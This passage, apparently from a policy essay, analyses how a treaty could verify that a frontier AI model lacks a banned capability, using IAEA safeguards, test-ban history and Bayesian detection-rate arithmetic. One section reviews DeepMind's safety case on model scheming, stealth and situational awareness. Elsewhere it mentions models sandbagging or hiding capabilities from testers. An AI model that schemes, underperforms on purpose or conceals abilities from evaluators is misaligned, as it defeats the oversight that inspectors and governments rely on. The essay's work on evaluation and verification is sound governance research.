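The result is rarely zero because no measurement is perfect. Inspectors therefore ask whether the difference is larger than measurement error could explain.

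The IAEA's annual conclusions depend on how much access it had. For states with only a standard safeguards agreement, it concludes that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. This conclusion does not cover undeclared material, a gap that became obvious in 1991, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear programme while under safeguards.

Many states have since accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. After completing its evaluation of such a state, the IAEA can report that it found no indication of diversion and "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities". It then concludes that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Even this broader conclusion is a judgement based on what inspectors looked for and didn't find, and the IAEA renews it every year.

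Good records help an honest state support its declaration. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and later disclosed that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. Inspectors used years of operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium its pilot plant could have produced, and found the amount consistent with South Africa's declaration, allowing for the uncertainties.

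Iraq had to account for every weapon in its past, and Syria had to explain every contradiction that inspectors found. A state under IAEA safeguards has to keep accounts, open its sites and answer questions, while the IAEA is responsible for the conclusion. The safeguards system is the best template for State A, except that AI capability has no equivalent to the amount of fissile material needed for a bomb. That amount is several kilograms, so inspectors know roughly how much they must not lose track of.

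### What State A could submit

State A could support its claim that M lacks the capability by submitting training records, test results, and a structured argument for why this evidence supports the claim. The training records would cover the compute it used, the sources of the data, and every later version made from the same weights. The test results would include every attempt, successful or not, and the results on positive controls.

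The compute records allow a check much like the IAEA's. Suppose State A has 10,000 chips that can each perform about 10^15 operations a second, and its logs show that they ran at 40% of full speed for 90 days. That comes to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. State A attributes 2 × 10^25 to M and 0.9 × 10^25 to other work, which leaves 2 × 10^24 unexplained. If the measured speed could be off by 10%, the total could be off by about 3 × 10^24, so the difference may be measurement error, but it would also be enough for substantial further training. The inspectorate could report that it found no indication of undeclared training but cannot rule it out.

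Even perfect records would not show what M can do. Test results are more direct evidence, and they count for more if the inspectorate ran the tests, but they have the weaknesses of any null result. Much therefore depends on the argument that connects the evidence to the claim.

### A review of DeepMind's inability argument

Google DeepMind has published an argument of this kind about whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer doesn't share. DeepMind argued that a model could do this only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances that it can act on. The company tested for both abilities and concluded that the model did not have enough of either.

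*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined DeepMind's argument for about a day a week over three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method for breaking an argument into claims and looking for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn them. Each reviewer first read the argument alone. The group then checked its logic, worked out ways the model could cause harm, and built three cases against DeepMind's conclusion.

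They judged the evidence on whether the proxy tasks captured the ability, whether the model really did badly on them, and whether the results carried over to real use.

| Dimension | Support on stealth | Support on situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of the proxy tasks | Moderate | Weak |
| Poor performance on the tasks | Moderate | Moderate |
| Transfer to real use | Weak | Weak |

The evidence was weakest for the most important claims. DeepMind had 11 tests of situational awareness, but nine were variations on one problem, in which the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A model that was aware of its situation could also fail them because it lacked persistence or skill with tools. Only two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful support.

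The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, though no one was trying to conceal anything. DeepMind had also not defined "severe harm", specified which tools and safeguards were part of the system, or shown that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming.

The reviewers who made these criticisms had little contact with DeepMind. They judged the argument by the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. They also praised the argument's clear structure and the company's decision to publish its tests.

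State A's task would be easier in one respect. The treaty defines the banned capability as a success rate on agreed proxy tasks, so State A wouldn't have to show that those tasks represent the real hazard, which the drafters assumed when they chose them. But State A would still have to argue from the model's performance under the elicitation methods testers tried to its likely performance under the best methods available. The review gives no reason to think it could do this with test results alone.

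### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, also argues partly from limited capability. It covers the risk that AI will speed up AI research too much for people to control. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude now wrote a large majority of the code merged into its products and that AI made its research significantly faster. But the company did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, and it rated the risk from automated research as low.

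*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, points out that Anthropic was less confident in that rating than before because its models had reached the ceiling of its best task-based tests. The argument therefore depends more on the company's estimate of how much its own work has sped up.

The rating soon stopped being a complete guide. In November, Anthropic made a forecast-based declaration about AI-assisted research. The declaration doesn't show that the August assessment was wrong, but a treaty that accepted such an argument should require State A to renew it within months.

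The document also shows why inspectors should check records instead of relying on general assurances. Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered some of its contractors' use of its models from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company did not notice the gap for eleven months. A state could likewise sincerely claim that its safeguards work and be mistaken.

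### When the required proof is impossible

Critics can argue that reversing the burden would amount to a ban, because a state can never prove that a model lacks a capability. Whether they are right depends on the standard of proof. Suppose again that the prior probability that M is capable is 60%. The table shows how sensitive the inspectorate's procedure would have to be for a null result to meet each standard, and how many positive controls in a row it would have to get right to establish that sensitivity with 95% confidence.

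| Required probability that M lacks the capability | Detection rate needed | Controls in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 83.3% | 17 |
| 90% | 92.6% | 39 |
| 95% | 96.5% | 84 |
| 99% | 99.3% | 444 |

At 20 working days per control, one team would need about seven years to test 84 controls and more than 35 years to test 444. Several teams could share the work for a 95% standard, but a 99% standard would in practice ban every model with this prior. Even 444 successes would not show that M resembles the controls. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument similarly point out that safety standards for machines such as aircraft can require a chance of failure of about one in a billion, which nobody knows how to demonstrate by observing a system's behaviour from outside.

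The parties should write an explicit ban if they want one. To give State A a real chance of clearing M, they should set a standard that the inspectorate has already shown it can meet with controls. State A could then close some of the remaining gap with other evidence, such as proof that it kept hazardous material out of the training data.

### When proof exposes secrets

Another objection is that stronger proof requires State A to reveal more. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this conflict between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. Each side needs enough information to know that the other is complying, but the same information may help it attack or outcompete the other.

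They express the transparency requirement as an inequality. Leaving out a discount for future gains, an agreement without inspections can hold only if:

- [*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side's own intelligence detects the attempt. *S* is the value the agreement creates, *G* is what the cheater would gain by succeeding, and *k* is the cost of trying. If *λ* is 10%, *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1, the agreement requires a detection chance of at least one in three.

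If the rival's satellites and spies would detect only one attempt in five, State A would have to admit inspectors to raise the chance of detection. But what the inspectors learned might also give the rival more reason to attack State A or break the agreement. If no level of access satisfies both sides, no agreement is possible.

Coe and Vaynman use this to explain Iraq's behaviour. In their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured other states. An inspectorate that treated every refusal by State A as evidence about M could likewise mistake a security concern for concealment.

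Controlled disclosure is a partial answer. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) describes how the company showed METR and an internal review team every passage removed from the public version and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. For its review of the February 2026 report, METR saw five redacted passages and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

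But METR is not a rival power, and a company can choose its reviewers. Secure hardware might eventually let inspectors check records without copying them. Daley warns that even then, better analysis would let a rival infer more secrets from the same records.

A treaty can limit the exposure by listing in advance what State A must show and who may see it. An open-ended duty to prove absence has no such limit, which is a strong argument against it. Each submission that fails to convince the rival becomes a reason to demand another, so State A can't know at the start how much it will have to reveal.

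### When nobody can check the claim

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) of METR raises a more basic difficulty, arguing that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove. No company's public claims cover all the important questions either. Cotra thinks companies and independent investigators need to produce far more concrete evidence about the risk before outsiders can audit such claims.

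Treaty drafters can partly avoid this problem by writing the claim themselves. "M is safe" is as vague as the claims Cotra criticises, but inspectors can check a claim such as "M failed all 60 sealed tasks under the agreed elicitation standard". This claim is much narrower, though, and inferring from it that M lacks the banned capability still depends on scientific judgement.

Cotra would also have investigators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outsiders can judge whether they did their job well. State A's rival would want this too, since it has to trust the inspectorate's conclusion about M. The inspectorate could publish the reasons for its judgement alongside its detection rates, leaving out hazardous tasks and State A's secrets.

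### Producing evidence and proving absence

A duty to produce specified evidence and a duty to prove absence fail in different ways:

| | Duty to produce specified evidence | Duty to prove absence |
|---|---|---|
| State A fails if | An item is missing, late or false | Too much doubt about M remains |
| An honest state can comply | Yes, if it knew the list before training | Only if the tests are good enough |
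| State A must reveal | The items on the list | Whatever it takes to convince |
| A dangerous model can pass | Yes, if the records are in order | Yes, if the tests miss the capability |

The duty to produce is fairer and easier to enforce, but it isn't enough. If 30 of 100 declared models had the banned capability and every state supplied perfect records, a treaty that required only records would clear all 30. Records help inspectors test a model well and notice contradictions, but someone still has to decide what the evidence shows.

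The treaty should therefore place the whole burden of production on State A, which has the evidence. If an item is missing, M should stay restricted until State A supplies it, and this should not require a finding that M is capable. Knowingly submitting a false record should be a breach, whatever M can do.

State A should also bear the burden of persuasion, but only on a claim that evidence can support. It should have to establish that M stays below the trigger level under the agreed procedure, to a standard that the inspectorate has shown it can meet. If State A succeeds, the inspectorate should follow the IAEA's example and report that it found no indication of the banned capability in this version of M, by these methods and as of this date.

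## Combining the rules into one treaty procedure

State A can only show that M stays below the trigger level if the treaty has already set that level, agreed on a test and specified which models must take it. One workable procedure has eight steps:

| Step | Who acts | What goes on record | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declaration | State A, before training starts | Planned compute, sites, data sources and any parent model | State A trains another model in secret |
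| 2. Check of the trigger fact | Inspectors | Estimated compute and its range of uncertainty | Extra training too small to stand out from measurement error |
| 3. Presumption | Nobody; it applies automatically | The date and the fact behind it | It restricts harmless models and misses dangerous ones below the trigger |
| 4. Test to the agreed standard | A qualified team from the inspectorate | Every attempt, the methods used and the results on positive controls | The capability appears only under methods the team didn't try |
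| 5. Comparison with the trigger level | Inspectorate staff who did not run the test | The upper bound on M's success rate, next to the trigger level | A lucky or unlucky sample, or a margin of the wrong width |
| 6. Dated clearance or restriction | The inspectorate's board | The version of M, the methods, the date and the reasons | Better methods appear before the clearance expires |
| 7. Retest | A different team, after six months or as soon as the weights change | The new result next to the old one | A harmless model fails by bad luck |
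| 8. Dispute | A panel of outside experts | The panel's findings and any dissent | The experts share a mistaken assumption |

### Taking M through the steps

M took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, twice the compute trigger, so a 10% error in the inspectors' estimate would still leave it above the trigger. For a model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the same error could put the estimate above the trigger when the true figure is below it. The treaty should apply the presumption if any part of the estimated range lies above the trigger. A state can narrow that range by keeping more accurate logs.

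The presumption takes effect without a vote, so M stays restricted even if the parties deadlock. State A may run M only at inspected sites until the inspectorate clears it.

The test could take place at one of those sites or in a more secure data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* outlines a scheme that combines verification hardware in data centres with a mutually verified data centre that can process data without exposing it. Testing M in such a centre could protect both State A's weights and the inspectorate's sealed tasks. Until the parties build one, they will have to rely on inspected sites.

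If the parties assume that better elicitation could triple M's success rate, the trigger level is 3.3% and the test needs 89 tasks. Even if M fails them all, the inspectorate needs to know how often its procedure finds the capability in positive controls, which it should score by the same rule as M. A control that succeeds 10% of the time under the best methods, but only 3.3% under the team's, would go undetected 37% of the time in a 29-task test and 5% of the time in the 89-task test. The controls should include models close to the 10% threshold, because almost any team would catch one that succeeds 90% of the time.

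Even a harmless model is likely to fail a retest. If it succeeds at 1% of attempts, it passes an 89-task test only 41% of the time and has about a 3% chance of passing all four retests it would face in two years. But if State A can request unlimited retests, a model exactly at the trigger level could eventually pass by chance. Tested every month, it would have a 46% chance of passing at least once in a year. The treaty should therefore limit how often a state can request a retest, and the team should concentrate on methods that didn't exist at the time of the first test.

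In a dispute, the panel should decide only questions that experts can answer, such as whether the testers followed the standard or wrongly dismissed a success as a memorised answer. M keeps its current status while the panel works. If the panel can't agree on whether to lift M's restriction, M stays restricted, because State A has the burden of persuasion. A rival that challenges a clearance should have to bring something new, such as a method that finds the capability in controls where the inspectorate's procedure missed it.

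The panel's answer does not settle how governments will react. Panda and McKeon (2026) point out in *Trust, but P(verify)* that AI researchers often confuse IAEA safeguards with arms control, in which the parties themselves judge whether a rival is complying with the agreement. Up to the retest, M's procedure resembles the IAEA's work, but once a dispute begins, State A's rival will also judge for itself whether State A is complying. The inspectorate should therefore write its findings so that a suspicious government can follow the reasoning.

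### What each rule misses by itself

| Rules in force | Dangerous models they clear | Harmless models they restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation standard alone | Those that need better methods than the standard requires | Few |
| Margin alone | Those that refuse or lack a tool during a careless test | Those between the trigger level and the banned threshold |
| Presumption alone | Those below the compute trigger | All those above it |
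| Burden of proof alone | Those with good records and a weak test, if the standard of proof is low | Nearly all, if the standard of proof is beyond what tests can meet |
| All four | Those that hide the capability from a competent team, or that stay below the compute trigger | Those that fall within the margin or fail by bad luck |

Combining the rules doesn't remove every error in the table, but each rule limits the damage from another. The presumption restricts M before anyone has tested it, and the test gives State A a way to rebut the presumption. The elicitation standard deals with refusals and missing tools, so the margin only has to allow for smaller improvements.

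### Setting the limit on doubt

As with the standard of proof, the inspectorate should clear M only if the probability *p* that M is capable is below *B*/(*B* + *C*), where *C* is the harm from clearing M if it is capable and *B* is the harm from restricting M if it is not. The expected harm is *p* × *C* from clearing M and (1 − *p*) × *B* from restricting it, and the two are equal when *p* is exactly *B*/(*B* + *C*).

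If the harm from a false clearance is set at 100 and the harm from a false bar at 5, the limit is 5/105, or 4.8%. The limit depends only on the ratio of the two harms, here 20 to 1, so the parties don't have to express either one in money or lives.

With a 30% prior and a 90% detection rate, a null result leaves a 4.1% chance that M has the capability. The expected harm is 4.1 from clearing M and 4.8 from restricting it, so the inspectorate narrowly clears it. If the procedure finds the capability only half the time, the chance that M has it after a null result is 17.6%. The expected harm is then 17.6 from clearing M and 4.1 from restricting it, so M stays restricted.

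The 4.1% figure assumes that no harmless model fails, so that three dangerous and 70 harmless models pass out of 100. If a fifth of the harmless models failed by bad luck, 56 would pass along with the same three dangerous ones. The chance that a model which passed was dangerous would then be 5.1%, and the inspectorate would have to keep M restricted even though its test record was the same. A test that is too small therefore makes a pass less reassuring, as well as inconveniencing harmless models.

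At these levels of harm, the procedure is only slightly better than restricting everything. Restricting all 100 models does a total harm of 350, and clearing three dangerous ones does 300. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 96% would cut the 300 to 120. Spending money on better elicitation would probably do more good than refining the legal rules further.

The parties can do this arithmetic once, while drafting, and turn it into a required detection rate:

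- required *q1* = 1 − [*B* × (1 − prior)] / [*C* × prior]

With a 30% prior and costs of 100 and 5, the procedure must find the capability at least 88.3% of the time when it is present. Showing this with 95% confidence requires the inspectorate to find it in 25 out of 25 controls, or 38 out of 39. The draft standard's 21 out of 22 supports a rate of only 80%, so parties with these costs would need to tighten it. The inspectorate can then apply a pass mark instead of announcing a probability for each model, which the state concerned would be sure to contest.

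### When the two states disagree

State A and its rival will not accept the same inputs. Suppose State A puts the loss from a false bar at 20 because M is valuable to its economy. Its limit is then 20/(20 + 100), or 16.7%. The rival keeps the loss from a false bar at 5 but puts the loss from a false clearance at 1,000, so its limit is 0.5%. They may also disagree about the prior. The table assumes a detection rate of 90%.

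| Prior | Chance that M is capable after a null result | State A's limit, 16.7% | Middle limit, 4.8% | Rival's limit, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | Clear | Clear | Restrict |
| 30% | 4.1% | Clear | Clear | Restrict |
| 60% | 13.0% | Clear | Restrict | Restrict |

With these costs, the two states would disagree about M even if they had the same prior. But both would consider a procedure inadequate if it finds the capability only half the time, because a negative result would lower a 30% prior only to 17.6%, which is above even State A's limit.

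Better evidence can settle many disputes about the prior. Suppose both states accept the 4.8% limit, but State A's prior is 30% and the rival's is 60% because of M's heavy training compute. If the procedure's detection rate were 97%, M would be below the limit on either prior. State A could instead offer evidence from outside the test, such as proof that it removed hazardous material from the training data, but this would have to cut the rival's odds by a further factor of just over three. As the inspectorate tests more models, its records will also help both sides estimate how many models past the trigger have the capability.

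Testing cannot reveal the right ratio of harms, but the treaty can change the harms themselves. If State A can keep using a restricted M at inspected sites, a mistaken restriction harms it less. If that reduced *B* from 5 to 2, the limit would drop to 2.0%, and M, at 4.1%, would stay restricted. A gentler restriction therefore justifies a stricter test, so the two sides can trade one for the other.

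### Three inspections or seven

Daley's example of the 1963 test-ban talks shows why governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

If seismographs left 70 unexplained events in a year and one of them was a secret test, inspectors who picked sites at random would have a 4% chance of finding it with three visits and a 10% chance with seven. A seismologist could calculate those chances, and improve them by picking the most suspicious sites, but could not say which would be enough to deter a cheat or satisfy a government.

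In April 1963, President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that they had already come down from about twenty inspections to seven. In their letter, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), they attributed the remaining gap to "two different lines of reasoning".

Khrushchev often said that more than three inspections would amount to spying, according to the State Department's official history, *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Kennedy's administration was divided over how many inspections it needed. In a December 1962 letter to Khrushchev, Kennedy (1963) called inspections essential, partly because Congress was concerned about them but also because they were central to a reliable agreement.

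An AI treaty should put its cost ratio, or the pass mark that follows from it, in the signed text, because figures discussed informally can be misunderstood. In late 1962, Soviet officials had informal conversations with the American negotiator Arthur Dean, without an interpreter, and came away with the impression that Washington would accept two to four inspections a year. Dean said the figure had been eight to ten. Khrushchev wrote to accept the lower number, and Kennedy replied that Dean had not offered it.

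They also disagreed about what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to agree on the number first and the details later, while Kennedy and Macmillan thought nobody could agree on a number before knowing how inspections would work. Kennedy and Macmillan had the better argument for a treaty like M's, because a limit of 4.8% means little until the parties have defined a detection and decided who tests the controls.

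The letter also mentioned a proposal by neutral countries for a quota of inspections spread over several years, which each side could use more flexibly than an annual quota. Negotiators of an AI treaty could copy this. For example, each party might be allowed to demand ten extra retests over five years, which it could save for the models that worried it most.

None of this led to the wider ban. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow inspections, and the three governments banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. If AI negotiators can't agree on how much doubt to accept, they might likewise restrict only what they can measure, such as training compute, and leave capability out.

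### Worst-case thinking

Governments that fear a catastrophe will be tempted to set the acceptable doubt close to zero. Panda argues that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking, but accepts that governments find this harder as the possible consequences get worse. American planners, for example, never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. In AI, the usual fears are that a superintelligence will escape control or that an adversary will cross a crucial threshold first.

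If the rival rates the harm of a false clearance at 10,000 instead of 100, the limit drops to 0.05%. With a 30% prior, the inspectorate would then have to find the capability in more than 2,500 controls in a row. This would amount to a ban on every model past the trigger, even though nobody had proposed one.

A weapon that could kill millions may justify the figure of 10,000 despite Panda's warning. The more common mistake will probably be to count the same fear several times. A nervous negotiator can raise the cost of a false clearance, choose a high prior, use the lowest plausible detection rate and widen the margin, and each choice will look prudent by itself. For instance, using a 60% prior and an 80% detection rate instead of 30% and 90% raises the calculated chance that M is capable from 4.1% to 23%. The parties should use their best estimates for the prior and the detection rate, state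 how uncertain these are, and express their fear of a catastrophe in the cost ratio.

### Who would accept such a treaty

Opinion in the second half of 2026 ranged from detailed work on verification to outright rejection of AI arms control.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026) examines how the two countries could turn goals for AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check. It discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. In M's case, inspectors might question engineers and read records, State A might prove mathematically, without revealing the data, that it ran a certain computation, and equipment in the data centre might log how the chips were used.

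All three mechanisms could support the burden of production and confirm the compute behind a presumption, but a claim about what a model can do would also need an elicitation standard. None of the three could set the margin, which depends on how much M's score might rise with better elicitation. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research, testing and contact with officials and industry.

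Martin and Kelly (2026) are more confident in a two-part proposal published the same month on the legal site Just Security. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that states can constrain development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

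Reporting requires a burden of production, and auditors need an elicitation standard to judge whether a developer tested its model properly. Those two rules might be enough if the treaty constrained only the development process. A limit on capability would also need a safety margin and a presumption, because an audit of State A's process would leave M's abilities uncertain.

James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". Lewis says any AI agreement requires a small number of parties who see the same danger and agree that they need to address it. In August, Lewis thought that China and Russia appeared unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States, and that China seemed to believe it could manage those risks without pausing development.

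Lewis also doubts that biology suits this kind of control. The equipment is dual-use, so earlier negotiators considered restrictions on breweries. Evidence can also mislead. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons production. Lewis adds that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI does not change this. A government that agreed with Lewis would consider a false clearance less harmful than M's rival does.

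Much of this concerns political will, which no procedure can supply. Lewis would start by asking what existing agreements such as the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention lack. If a new agreement followed, the history Lewis recounts suggests that the margin and the presumption would need the most care. Lewis says that in conventional arms talks, China made sure to propose thresholds that covered American weapons and not its own. A compute trigger could likewise cover only one side's models if the other side trained its models more efficiently, so the parties should work out which existing models each proposed figure would cover before they debate it.

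Dodge and Hochberg (2026) object more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that the United States and China are investing so heavily in AI because it could greatly increase a state's power. For a government that shares their view, a false bar is a serious strategic loss, and none of the four rules would make the treaty attractive.

### Warning without a cap

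Daley considers a weaker bargain in which the United States and China would stay free to carry out large training runs but would declare to each other in advance any run above a certain amount of compute. An undeclared or unmonitored run of that size would break the agreement. Laboratories and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access if they didn't match.

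Under this agreement, State A would declare M's training run, and its rival would learn to expect a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. State A could then use M however it liked. The agreement would need only one of the four rules, the burden of proof, and only the part that obliges State A to produce evidence. An elicitation standard would become useful if the states also wanted to exchange test results, since a state could report finding nothing after a weekend of testing or after a month. The agreement would set no capability limit for a margin or presumption to enforce.

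Daley thinks such a bargain is plausible if both countries expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to last. A state that believed a lead could become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival, although the state that was behind might welcome the arrangement. Daley adds that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

The two governments have agreed to less than this so far. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes these as voluntary, non-binding confidence-building measures, not arms control. They include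 no verification or enforcement, so they need none of the four rules. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The September agreement weakens Lewis's claim that China would not talk, but only slightly, because talking commits neither side to anything. A warning agreement like Daley's would be a bigger step, and it would help with a later treaty by giving inspectors practice with declarations and compute records. Panda recommends doing the technical work now even if a political opening seems unlikely. American and Soviet scientists ran two Joint Verification Experiments, the first at the Nevada Test Site. The AI equivalent could be a joint trial in which teams from both countries look for a harmless hidden capability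 in the same set of controls. Each government would then see the other's testers at work before having to rely on their results.

### Signs that the procedure is failing

If the inspectorate never bars a model, the parties may have overestimated how many models have the capability, or the testers may be missing it. With a 30% prior and a 90% detection rate, the inspectorate should bar about 27 of every 100 models it tests, and it has only a 4% chance of clearing the first ten. Blind controls can help distinguish these explanations. If the testers still find the capability in the controls, the prior was probably too high. Otherwise the inspectorate should stop issuing clearances until it has fixed the procedure.

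The procedure may also never clear a model. If harmless models reliably pass, five restrictions in a row should happen by chance about once in 700 times. The inspectorate should then test models that it knows lack the capability. If these fail too, the test is too strict, perhaps because the margin is too wide or the scoring overstates what models can do. If they pass, the restricted models may be dangerous. The parties should also check whether any model could meet the standard of proof, because states that expect no model to be cleared have less reason to declare their next one.

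The most serious sign that the procedure is failing is that cleared models later show the capability. One case would not be enough to show this, since the procedure will sometimes clear a dangerous model. But at an error rate of 4.1%, the chance of three or more such cases among the first 20 cleared models is about 5%, low enough to justify a review. Investigators should first repeat the original test. If it now finds the capability, the first team was careless or unlucky. If only a newly invented method finds it, clearances last too long or the margin allows too little for progress in testing methods. If a method that was already available finds it, the elicitation standard was incomplete, and every other clearance under that standard is in doubt.

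Many such cases would stay hidden unless someone looked for them, because a state that finds a banned capability in its own cleared model has little reason to report it. The inspectorate should therefore have a separate team test cleared models with new methods between retests, and State A should have to accept this testing as a condition of M's clearance.
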